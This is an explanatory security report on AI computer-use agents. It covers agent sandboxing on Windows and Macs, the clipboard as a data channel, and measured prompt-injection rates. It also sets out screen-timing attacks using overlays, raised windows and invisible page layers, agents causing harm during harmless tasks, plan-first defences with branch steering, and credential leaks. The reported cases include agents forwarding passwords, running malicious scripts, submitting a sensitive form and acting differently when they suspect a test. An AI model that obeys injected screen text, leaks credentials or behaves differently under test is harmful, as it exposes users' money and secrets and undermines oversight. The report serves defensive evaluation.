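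Agents in this workspace could ask to read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Later preview builds let the user set each agent's access to "always allow", "ask every time" or "never allow". Many people keep most of their work in these folders, so choosing "always allow" gives up much of the benefit of a separate account. On some company computers, Windows also failed to remove the agent account's profile after the conversation ended, leaving more saved state behind.

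In June 2026, Microsoft announced a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers. One of its options, session isolation, separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft says this reduces the risk of fake windows, fake mouse or keyboard input, and leaks between sessions. Windows also records the agent's actions under the agent's own identity, so an investigator can tell them apart from the employee's.

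Microsoft made the system generally available on 7 October 2026, as it announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that a session container has its own account, desktop and clipboard, and that agents can use programs in it. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes session containers as the option for agents that need a graphical interface. But Microsoft's June post promised only non-interactive sessions in the first release. It isn't clear how much desktop control the October version supports, so a company should test its accounting program in a session container before relying on one.

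Some of the new management features don't cover session containers. Clubic reports that only process containers on Windows can list the access attempts they blocked. Microsoft plans to let administrators add rules on top of the developer's soon, and those will also apply to process containers. A process container restricts a program's access to files and the network but doesn't give the agent a separate desktop.

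According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation, servers in Windows's own registry of tools also run, by default, in a separate session under an agent account.

### Rules for working on the user's own desktop

Claude Code and Codex can both work on the desktop that the user is signed in to, where their main limits are rules in the harness. The Claude Code column in the table draws on the command-line documentation and on Anthropic's *Desktop application*, which covers the desktop version as of September 2026. The Codex column describes the Mac version in May 2026, and OpenAI may have changed these rules since.

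| | Claude Code, September–October 2026 | Codex on a Mac, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| macOS permissions | Accessibility and Screen Recording | Accessibility and Screen Recording |
| How long an app approval lasts | One session, or 30 minutes if the session started through Dispatch | The user can choose "Always allow", which lasts until they remove it |
| Browsers | View only | Full use in approved browsers |
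| Terminals | Click only | Blocked |
| Other apps' windows | Hidden by default while Claude works | Codex can work in the background |
| How to stop the agent | Esc, or Ctrl+C in the terminal for the command-line version | The user can stop the task or take over |

**macOS permissions.** macOS normally prevents programs from recording or clicking in other programs' windows. The Screen Recording permission lets the agent's software take screenshots, and the Accessibility permission lets it click and type. Both apply to the whole desktop, so the harness has to enforce any restriction to particular apps. For the command-line version of Claude Code, the user has to grant Screen Recording to the terminal app, and other programs started from that terminal may then be able to record the screen too.

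**App approvals.** An approval that expires limits how long a hijacked agent can use an app without asking again. The shorter limit for Dispatch, which lets people send Claude tasks from a phone, makes sense because the user may be away from the computer. Codex's "Always allow" is more convenient, but the approval stays saved. If a user chose it for the mail program in May, a hostile document in November could lead Codex to open that program without asking again. OpenAI advises using "Always allow" only for apps that the user trusts Codex to operate automatically.

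Claude can see browsers and trading platforms in screenshots but can't click or type in them. Anthropic says the browser limit steers Claude towards its dedicated browser tools. Trading platforms are probably limited because one wrong click can lose money. Codex can use an approved browser, including pages where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI warns that websites may treat Codex's clicks as the user's own.

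A command typed into a terminal window runs with the user's full access, outside the agent's sandbox, so Codex can't operate terminals. It also can't operate its own window, where it might approve its own requests. Nor can it sign in as an administrator or accept the computer's security and privacy prompts.

Claude can click and scroll in terminals and programming tools but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts there. Clicks alone can still be dangerous, because Claude could change a project's code with its file tools and then click Run in the programming tool, which would run the code outside the sandbox. That may be why Anthropic's approval prompt still warns that access to such an app is equivalent to shell access. The prompt also warns that Finder, the Mac's file browser, can read or change any file.

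**Hidden windows.** Claude Code hides apps the user hasn't approved, so that Claude interacts only with approved ones and private windows stay out of the screenshots. The command-line version keeps the terminal visible to the user but leaves it out of screenshots, so text from the agent's own session can't return to the model as if it were part of another app. A hidden app stays open, and an approved app can still pass it a file or a link. Anthropic warns that Claude may affect a denied app indirectly this way.

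**Stopping the agent.** The user can stop Claude by pressing Esc in any app. Claude Code intercepts the key press to keep it from reaching the app on the screen. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, a prompt injection could use the key to dismiss a dialog box.

**Simultaneous use.** Only one Claude Code session at a time can control the computer, and it keeps control until the session ends. Without this rule, two agents could move the same pointer or type into each other's windows. On a Mac, several Codex agents can work at once, each with its own cursor, according to Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (April 2026). On Windows, Codex takes over the active desktop while it works, according to Business Standard's *Now, you can run Codex on Windows from ChatGPT mobile app*. The user can notice mistakes more easily this way, but it is harder to use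 the computer for anything else while Codex is working.

### Using a locked Mac

Since 21 May 2026, Codex has been able to use apps on a locked Mac after the user sends it a task from a phone or another connected device. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that the Mac shows a message that Codex is using it. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer computer use in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

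Codex can unlock a Mac when a task needs an app, but the user has to enable this feature first. Codex then installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process. The plug-in checks that the unlock request comes from an active Codex task, then unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display so a passer-by can't read the screen. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. Other programs can't use the plug-in to unlock the computer.

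These safeguards protect against someone standing at the computer, the person a lock screen is meant to keep out. They do little against a receipt containing hostile instructions that the agent reads while the employee is at lunch, because the unlock request would come from a genuine Codex task. The cover on the displays would also hide the agent's mistakes from colleagues nearby. OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks involving payments, credentials or account settings, which is hard to combine with locked use. A company could reasonably allow locked use for testing an app overnight but not for entering totals in its accounts.

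### Computer use in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, but the agent's computer use happens outside it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (November 2026 version) states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications.

The virtual machine's limits therefore don't apply to Claude's clicks and typing. Suppose the employee gives Cowork access only to the receipts folder. Code in the virtual machine can't open the payroll folder next to it. But if the employee also approves a spreadsheet program for computer use, Claude could use that program to open the payroll file. The virtual machine's network proxy also wouldn't check a message Claude sent from the employee's mail program.

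Cowork asks the user to approve each app, blocks some trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and lets the user block others. It also scans for signs of prompt injection. But an approved app can open one that the user hasn't approved. In Anthropic's example, a link that Claude clicks in an approved mail program may open in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from viewing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. An attacker could put stolen text in the link's address, and Chrome would send it to the attacker's server when it opened the page.

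On macOS 15 or later, Cowork works in background windows by default, so the user can carry on with something else. But the user may be less likely to notice a wrong click than when Claude takes over the whole screen.

Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky actions such as transferring funds, but warns that this training doesn't always work. It strongly advises against managing financial accounts with computer use. The expenses agent comes close to doing this when it works in the accounting program, which is another reason to give it a separate machine and a login with few permissions. As of November 2026, customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can't use the feature.

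### The clipboard carries data both ways

The clipboard holds whatever someone last copied, and programs on the same desktop normally share it. An agent working there may therefore receive text from apps the user never approved.

For example, the employee copies a bank password from a password manager, and the agent then tries to paste an invoice number into a notes field in the accounting program. The password appears in the field instead, and the next screenshot puts it in the model's context. Hiding or blocking the password manager wouldn't have helped, because the password was already on the clipboard. A hijacked agent could also paste repeatedly to collect whatever the employee copies during the day.

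The clipboard can also carry text from the agent to the person. Agents may paste long text instead of typing it, which replaces whatever the employee had copied. If the employee has just copied a supplier's account number, their next paste into a payment form could insert the agent's text. This can happen by accident, even when the agent has its own cursor, because the agent and the employee still share a clipboard. A hijacked agent could deliberately replace the account number with an attacker's, and the employee would then make the payment themselves.

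The agent could also leave a command on the clipboard for a developer to paste into a terminal. Codex's rule against operating terminals wouldn't prevent this, because the developer does the pasting. A hostile web page can cause the same harm without taking control of the agent, because a script on the page can replace a harmless-looking line with a different command as the agent copies it.

Claude Code lists clipboard access as an extra permission in the prompt to approve an app. According to its documentation, Codex can use the clipboard in an approved app. Anthropic says Claude Code's click-only limit rules out typing and keyboard shortcuts. That limit could be weaker if Claude could place a command on the clipboard and then click Paste in a terminal's menu, a case Anthropic's description doesn't mention. Neither company's documentation gives test results for clipboard attacks.

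Running the agent in a virtual machine keeps its clipboard separate from the host computer's only if clipboard sharing is off. Many people turn sharing on for convenience, which lets data pass between the two machines in a way that the rules on folders and network traffic don't cover.

| Clipboard setting | Can code in the virtual machine read what the employee copies? | Can the employee paste hostile text from the virtual machine? |
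|---|---|---|
| Shared both ways | Yes | Yes |
| Into the virtual machine only | Yes | No |
| Out of the virtual machine only | No | Yes |
| Off | No | No |

If the virtual machine can read the employee's clipboard, a malicious program there could check it every second and send any password it found to a server that the network rules allow, even if the agent clicked nothing. Sharing in the other direction lets the virtual machine put hostile text on the employee's clipboard, but that text usually does harm only if the employee pastes it somewhere.

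Microsoft offers a one-way clipboard for Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365, its hosted Windows desktops (Microsoft, 2024). The right direction depends on the task. If the employee only needs to copy results from the agent's machine, a clipboard that works only in that direction keeps the passwords they copy from reaching the agent, but they still have to check what they paste. The expenses agent doesn't need a shared clipboard, because the company can give it the totals in a file.

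A separate Windows session has its own clipboard, which avoids most of these problems on a single computer. A process container runs within the user's own environment, so it needs explicit rules. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms lists controls for the clipboard, display and graphical interface. TClone gives each copied desktop its own clipboard, but each clipboard presumably starts with the original's contents, so a password the user copied just before the agent started would be in every copy.

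## How can the screen mislead an agent?

Even on a separate machine with a narrow login, the expenses agent has to decide where to click by looking at screenshots. They can mislead it in three ways:

- **An injected instruction:** The agent opens a supplier's receipt to check an amount. A line at the bottom says to update the supplier's bank details in the accounting program, and the agent does so.
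- **A changed screen:** The agent takes a screenshot and decides to click "Save draft". Before the click lands, a month-end reminder opens with its "Post to ledger" button in the same place, and the click posts an unfinished entry.
- **An ordinary request with a harmful result:** The employee asks the agent to email a folder of receipts to an outside accountant. One file in the folder is a list of the finance team's passwords, and the agent sends it with the rest.

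Each problem needs its own defence. A filter for hostile text wouldn't flag the reminder or the request to send the folder. Checking that the screen hasn't changed wouldn't help if the hostile line was on the receipt all along.

### Instructions on the screen

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds on a screen, because programs often display legitimate ones. A form may require dates in a certain format, and a dialog may require the user to close one month before opening the next. As in the rest of the agent's context, nothing in a screenshot marks which words came from the accounting program and which came from a stranger's receipt.

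Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which report their tests of new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives separate figures for computer use. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

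Newer models resist injections far better on general tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the July card for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark covers agents in general, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the computer-use figures.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
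|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General agent benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General agent benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | General agent benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | General agent benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

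Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. The attack success rate for computer use has therefore probably fallen since February, but the size of the drop can't be determined from the general benchmark. Opus 4.6's attack success rate after 200 attempts was 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

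In an independent test of computer use, attacks often succeeded against slightly older models. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, ran 216 computer-use tasks from VPI-Bench, a benchmark that puts hostile instructions on the screen. The attacks succeeded on 65.3% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.3% with Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's own browser test of Opus 4.5, described in its post on prompt injection defenses, 8.0% of attacks worked against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The two tests used different attacks and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

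Companies' injection results for computer use are hard to compare. In a VentureBeat comparison from around May 2026, Anthropic was the only one of four developers to publish injection results for computer use. OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), Meta used a benchmark of 97 agent tasks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

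### One attempt or many

For an agent that reads documents from outsiders, the success rate of repeated attempts to mislead it is a safer guide than the rate for a single attempt. A stranger who sends the company one untested receipt gets only one attempt, but a supplier who sends receipts every week gets many, as does an attacker who first practises on their own copy of the agent.

On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, about 38% of attacks would succeed within ten tries and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some test cases are much harder to attack than others. A company that assumed independent attempts would overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker, and one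 that looked only at the 4.7% would badly underestimate it.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). They aren't a random sample, because real attackers can invent methods the testers didn't think of. Willison (2026) makes this point about a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. He agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

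Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that its November 2026 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

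### What can happen before a click lands

An agent that works from screenshots always acts on an old picture, because the model needs a few seconds to choose an action and other programs can change the screen in the meantime. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. People have the same problem when a pop-up appears under the mouse pointer, but they keep watching the screen as they move and can often stop in time.

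*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, April 2026) measured the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks with one model can't give a typical figure for all agents, but a program can open a window in a small fraction of even the shortest gap.

The timeline below applies the average gap to the expenses agent and assumes that the reminder opens after one second.

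| Time after the screenshot | What happens | What is at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness captures the screen and sends it to the model | "Save draft" |
| 1 second | The reminder opens | "Post to ledger" |
| 1–6.5 seconds | The model examines the old picture and chooses the point where it shows "Save draft" | "Post to ledger" |
| 6.5 seconds | The harness clicks that point | "Post to ledger" |

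The model's reasoning is correct for the picture it received, so training it to resist hostile instructions wouldn't help.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a March study of browser agents, define the failure more generally. It occurs when

s꜀ ≠ sᵤ and Bind(a, s꜀) ≠ Bind(a, sᵤ)

Here s꜀ is the state of the page when the agent checks it, sᵤ is its state when the action takes effect, and a is the action. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that the action refers to in state s. In the timeline, Bind changes from "Save draft" to "Post to ledger". The definition also covers cases where the button stays the same but the value the agent relied on changes, such as when an agent decides to approve a payment shown as $500 and the amount changes to $700 before it clicks.

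### Attacks on a desktop and in a browser

Xu tested three kinds of attack, each triggered one second after the screenshot:

- **Overlay:** a new window appears. Xu tried a small banner in the corner, a warning dialog in the centre and a window that covered the whole screen.
- **Raised window:** the attacker prepares a hidden window in advance and brings it to the front over the button that the agent is about to click.
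- **Invisible page layer:** hostile code places a transparent layer over a web page. The page looks exactly the same, but the layer catches the click and sends the form to the attacker.

The banner and the dialog redirected none of Claude's clicks. The banner was too far from the button, and the agent usually reported that it couldn't continue when the dialog was in the way. The other attacks often worked, with these results for 45 trials each:

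| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window over the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible page layer | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had positioned the raised window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly below it, so Qwen's 0% doesn't show that it detected the window. An attacker who knew which model the company used could move the window to where that model tends to click.

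To carry out these attacks, an attacker must be able to run code in the same desktop session, for example through a malicious app or browser extension. An attacker with that access could often read the user's files or clipboard without waiting for the agent to click. Misleading the agent also lets the attacker make it confirm something, such as a payment. Giving the agent its own machine, with little other software on it, would remove many of the opportunities for these attacks.

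The browser study assumed a much weaker attacker, who controls only a web page that the agent visits. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages changed in three ways while the agent was choosing its action:

- **Layout changes:** a subscription pop-up covers a link, a carousel moves on to another advert, or a late advert pushes the intended item aside.
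- **Data changes:** a price, bid or stock level changes. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket for at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700.
- **Expiry:** a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to exclude automated programs) runs out before the agent submits it.

The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. All 15 successes involved layout changes and came from Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, which select a named element on the page instead of a point on the screen. Their clicks still reach an element that has moved and usually fail harmlessly if it has disappeared. But selecting the right "Buy" button doesn't help when the price has changed, and all ten agents failed every case involving data changes or expiry.

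An expired password may only make the agent repeat the same steps, but a changed price can cost money. A dishonest shop could charge more than the price it displays without having to time a price change, so data changes probably matter most on honest sites where prices change quickly.

### Checking the screen again just before acting

Both studies tested a second check immediately before the action. Xu's version, for desktops, takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click if any of three layers detects a change:

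1. **The click area:** the check compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the chosen point. It cancels the click if a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, falls below 0.92.
2. **The rest of the screen:** it cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the other pixels have changed noticeably.
3. **The list of open windows:** it cancels the click if a new window has a suspicious word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

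The table shows how many of the attacks on Claude each layer stopped.

| Attack | Stopped | Layer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Warning dialog | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Window over the whole screen | 45 of 45 | Click area in 30, rest of the screen in 15 |
| Raised window | 45 of 45 | Click area |
| Invisible page layer | 1 of 45 | Rest of the screen, by chance |

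Checking the window list did not detect the raised window because that window was already on the list, though hidden, when the agent took its first screenshot. The invisible layer passed the whole check because it did not change the screenshot. The layer failed only once, because of an unrelated animation on the page.

Xu reports that the check stopped all 180 attacks of the first two kinds. The 90 that used the full-screen or raised window are the more useful test, because the corner banner and the dialog, used in the other 90, hadn't redirected any clicks even without the defence.

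The check added less than 0.1 seconds to each action and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. But Xu set the limits on a clean desktop with little activity. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, so a chat notification could make the check cancel a click. The agent would then have to take a new screenshot and wait for the model again. On a busy desktop it might make little progress, and an attacker could stop it by making part of the screen flicker.

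The browser version monitors the page's internal structure instead of its appearance. While the model chooses an action, the browser records elements the page adds or removes, changes to text and certain properties, and changes in the size of visible elements. If it has recorded any change by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and tells the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the check, and none did with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising, because the agent couldn't see the updates. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

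However, cancelling an action leaves the task unfinished. If a one-time password expires, for example, the check can stop the agent from submitting it, but the employee still isn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advert, can cause unnecessary interruptions.

In principle, the browser check could detect Xu's invisible layer, since adding or activating a layer changes the page's structure, but neither study tested this. Xu suggests adding a similar check of page structure to the desktop version. A check inside the browser can't detect a window from another program that covers the page, so an agent that uses both the browser and the desktop would need both checks.

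Neither check closes the gap completely. In the browser study, about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the action. This is about 77 times shorter than a planning time of ten seconds, and an attacker would find it hard to predict when it occurs. To remove the gap, the browser would have to check and act in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent could send a click with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. For the accounting program, the condition might be that the total shown is still $1,284.50.

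Another suggestion is to have a model inspect the result after each action. This could catch mistakes that the earlier check missed, but it requires another model call at every step, and it comes too late if a click has already sent a payment.

### Harm from an ordinary request

Even when nobody has planted an instruction and the screen doesn't change, an agent can cause harm by doing what the user asked without noticing a danger along the way. To measure this, Ding and colleagues built OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks in which the user's request is harmless.

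In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a fake login page or a scam email. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm itself, for example by forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords or running a malicious set-up script. An action counts as harmful only if it has a harmful result, so opening a fake login page doesn't count as harmful if the agent doesn't enter personal information.

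Each agent tried every task three times and failed it if any run caused harm. A language model judged most of the results, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts. The table shows the percentage of tasks failed.

| Agent | Danger in the surroundings | Harm through the agent's own actions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
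| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 dividing up the tasks | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B (open model) | 100% | 95.0% | 97.7% |

The three-run rule raises these rates. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks and in one or two runs on another 55, so its average rate for a single run was between about 36% and 42%, compared with 48% in the table.

Fifty of the tasks also use pop-ups with misleading instructions tailored to the task, so these tasks are closer to prompt injection than to an ordinary request that goes wrong. Without these tasks, the rates would be about 49% for Opus and 69% for Sonnet, so the pop-ups don't explain the result.

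Some of the other tasks are debatable. In one, Opus recognised a gambling website and still wrote the trading guide the user had asked for. In another, it forwarded an abusive message after reading it. Some users would want the agent to do that, but hardly anyone would want it to enter their password on a fake page. All these cases count equally in the overall percentage.

Opus and Sonnet 4.5 are no longer Anthropic's newest models, and later ones may be better at noticing danger in an ordinary task. But that is a different skill from resisting prompt injection or refusing openly malicious requests, so progress against injection doesn't guarantee it. Opus 5.5 resists injections well, yet in Anthropic's agent tests it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

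At least one related case has occurred outside a benchmark. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It withholds most of the details to protect the organisations involved, so it isn't clear what led Claude to submit the form.

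### Why the agents missed the danger

When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had begun. A model can judge an openly malicious request at that point, but the passwords in the receipts folder may not appear on the screen until step six.

Ding and colleagues found three causes. Sometimes the agent never looked at the evidence. In the tasks with malicious set-up scripts, both Claude models read the project's instructions and ran the scripts without opening them. In other cases, the agent recognised the harmful content but didn't treat passing it on as harmful. Sometimes a disguise fooled the agent, though the stronger model did better in these cases. Opus worked out that some pop-ups weren't genuine browser messages, while Sonnet believed them.

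Dividing a task among several models made harm more likely. In CoAct-1, one model breaks the request into small steps and another carries them out on the screen. The second model may be told only to type a name into a box, without learning that the box belongs to a suspicious bank page. The researchers selected 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but that CoAct-1 had carried out. When they ran Sonnet again on these tasks, it caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original requests and in 79.1% when given the list of small steps instead.

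Larger steps helped the model that divides up the work refuse more tasks. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused five when each step allowed two actions on the screen, and 15 when it had to describe the whole task as one step of up to 20 actions. A company that uses several models should therefore probably give each of them the full request.

The researchers also tested two defences on 50 tasks where Opus had caused harm every time. Adding an instruction to look for harmful actions cut Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a separate program that monitors the screen and the agent's reasoning, cut the rate for EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, from 100% to 24%. It did this partly by refusing too much, since it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. For the expenses agent, a simpler protection would be to scan attachments for passwords before any email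 leaves the company.

### Fixing the plan before the agent looks at the screen

A different defence against injected instructions is to decide what the agent will do before it sees any untrusted content. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted this idea to computer use. Their system divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but never the screen. It writes a complete program in advance, with alternative branches for situations that might arise. For the expenses agent, the plan might be:

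1. Ask whether a notice is covering the window. If so, find its Close button and click it.
2. Ask whether the September page is open. If not, find September and click it.
3. Find the Travel box, click it and type 1,284.50.
4. Ask whether the box shows 1,284.50. If so, find Save and click it. Otherwise, stop.

A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan with a description, coordinates, or "yes" or "no". An ordinary program runs the steps and uses the answers to choose between branches. The second model can't add a step or change the order.

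This guarantees that only actions the planner wrote can run, in the order and under the conditions it set. The researchers call this control-flow integrity. If a receipt on the screen contains an instruction to email the payroll file, the agent can't follow it, because the plan has no step for writing an email. The guarantee holds even if the receipt misleads the second model, but it assumes that the attacker can't reach the planner or its instructions.

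The guarantee is weaker for an agent that controls a desktop than for one with well-defined tools, because a click's effect depends on where it lands. The plan requires the agent to click the Close button, but the second model determines where that button is.

Planning without seeing the screen is also difficult. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, with roughly half of the branches unused in any one run. Foerster and colleagues tested the protection on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without it. With the protection, the system completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

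The paper emphasises the 57%, but that figure is relevant only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked and the failures do no harm. The expenses agent can't safely enter the same totals five times, so the 28% is closer to what the company would get. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the protected system, because the researchers chose tasks that the unprotected agent had already completed. The unprotected agent would probably fail some of them on a second try.

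Foerster and colleagues also report that the design improved a small open model's results by up to 19%. But the protected model had three attempts per task, while the unprotected model appears to have had one. On a single attempt, the protected model completed 15.0% of the automatically scored tasks and the unprotected model about 17.7%. With the protection, the model used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

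### What a fixed plan leaves open

An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated two versions in a browser. In one, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. In the other, tiny changes to an advert's pixels made the second model return the advert's position instead of the position the plan required.

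The same could happen at step 1 of the expenses agent's plan. A fake notice could place its "Close" button where a click opens a malicious page. The attack can't add new steps, but the agent might then type the company's figures into that page in later steps.

The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the screenshot with the page's internal structure. It stopped the fake cookie notice in simple image adverts but failed against interactive adverts, which can alter the structure the check relies on. The second used a different model to confirm the answer. That model had trouble catching fake notices without also blocking legitimate clicks, and the pixel attack fooled it even at a strict setting. The second check also raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

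A fixed plan doesn't remove the time-of-check to time-of-use gap either, because the second model still takes time to find a button before the agent clicks it. A plan could include a check of the screen just before each click, but the paper doesn't test this.

This design suits some tasks better than others. The company knows the month's totals before the agent opens the accounting program, so the planner can write every step in advance. The planner would have much more trouble with a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox, because the messages determine what the agent has to do.

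The design also does not prevent harm from an ordinary request. If the employee asks the agent to email the receipts folder, the plan will include sending it, and the planner never sees the passwords inside. The employee could read the plan before it runs, but would find only the steps to attach the folder and click Send.

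## How can an agent work in a signed-in account without holding the password?

If the company moves its accounting program to the web, the expenses agent has to sign in through a browser before it can enter the month's totals. The company could give the model the password, but the model might leak it. *CredLeakBench* (October 2026) tested seven models with credentials and found that leaks to illegitimate destinations were a consistent problem. Some models leaked credentials while monitoring an inbox, when nobody had asked them to sign in anywhere.

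Restrictive rules reduced the leaks partly by making the models less likely to act. Explicitly checking the destination could improve security and help the models complete more genuine tasks. But even when a model avoided a phishing site, it rarely finished the task through a trusted one.

The company can keep the password away from the model, but signing in also creates a second secret, the session cookie.

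### From password to cookie

A typical sign-in has four steps:

1. The browser sends the username and password to the site over an encrypted connection.
2. The site checks them and asks for a one-time code, which an app on the employee's phone may compute from a stored secret and the current time.
3. If the code is right, the site opens a login session and sends the browser a long random string that identifies it. This string is the session cookie.
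4. The browser saves the cookie and attaches it to every later request to the site, which then doesn't ask for the password or the code again.

While it remains valid, a copied cookie can be more useful to a thief than the password, because it lets them start at step 4 and skip step 2, where a thief with only the password would get stuck. Notebookcheck similarly argues that the password isn't the problem with OpenAI's cloud browser.

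The cookie expires, some sites accept it only from the original device, and many ask for the password again before allowing changes to security settings. But changing the password doesn't end existing login sessions on every site, so a company that suspects the cookie was stolen should also sign the account out everywhere.

Browsers keep cookies in a profile, a folder that also holds the browsing history, settings and saved passwords. Sites usually mark session cookies so that scripts on a page can't read them, but a program that can open the profile folder or control the browser through its debugging interface may still be able to read them. The agent's code should therefore run somewhere without access to the folder or the interface.

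The table compares four ways to get the agent into an account.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What the agent's code may be able to read | What remains afterwards | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes over and types | The signed-in pages, and the login page if screenshots continue | The cookie, if it can reach the profile | The cookie | Sign out at the site and clear the browser's data |
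| A password manager fills the fields | The username and the signed-in pages | The cookie, and the password if it can run a script in the login page | The cookie, and sometimes a permission to sign in again | As above, and remove the permission |
| The profile is already signed in | Pages from any account in the profile that the agent opens | Cookies for all those accounts | The whole profile | Sign out of each site |
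| The agent has its own account | Pages that this account can open | This account's cookie | The cookie and the account | Disable the account and end its login sessions |

An agent with its own account still has to sign in, so the company has to combine the last arrangement with one of the others.

### When a person types the password

The harness stops at the login page, a person signs in, and the agent continues. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (November 2026) describes a version of this for a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. The user types the username and password into a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says it doesn't store them and the model can't see them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address.

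The login session lasts until it expires or the user clears the cookies, so later tasks can use the account without another sign-in. As recently as July, OpenAI limited the cloud browser to public pages and said it wouldn't accept credentials.

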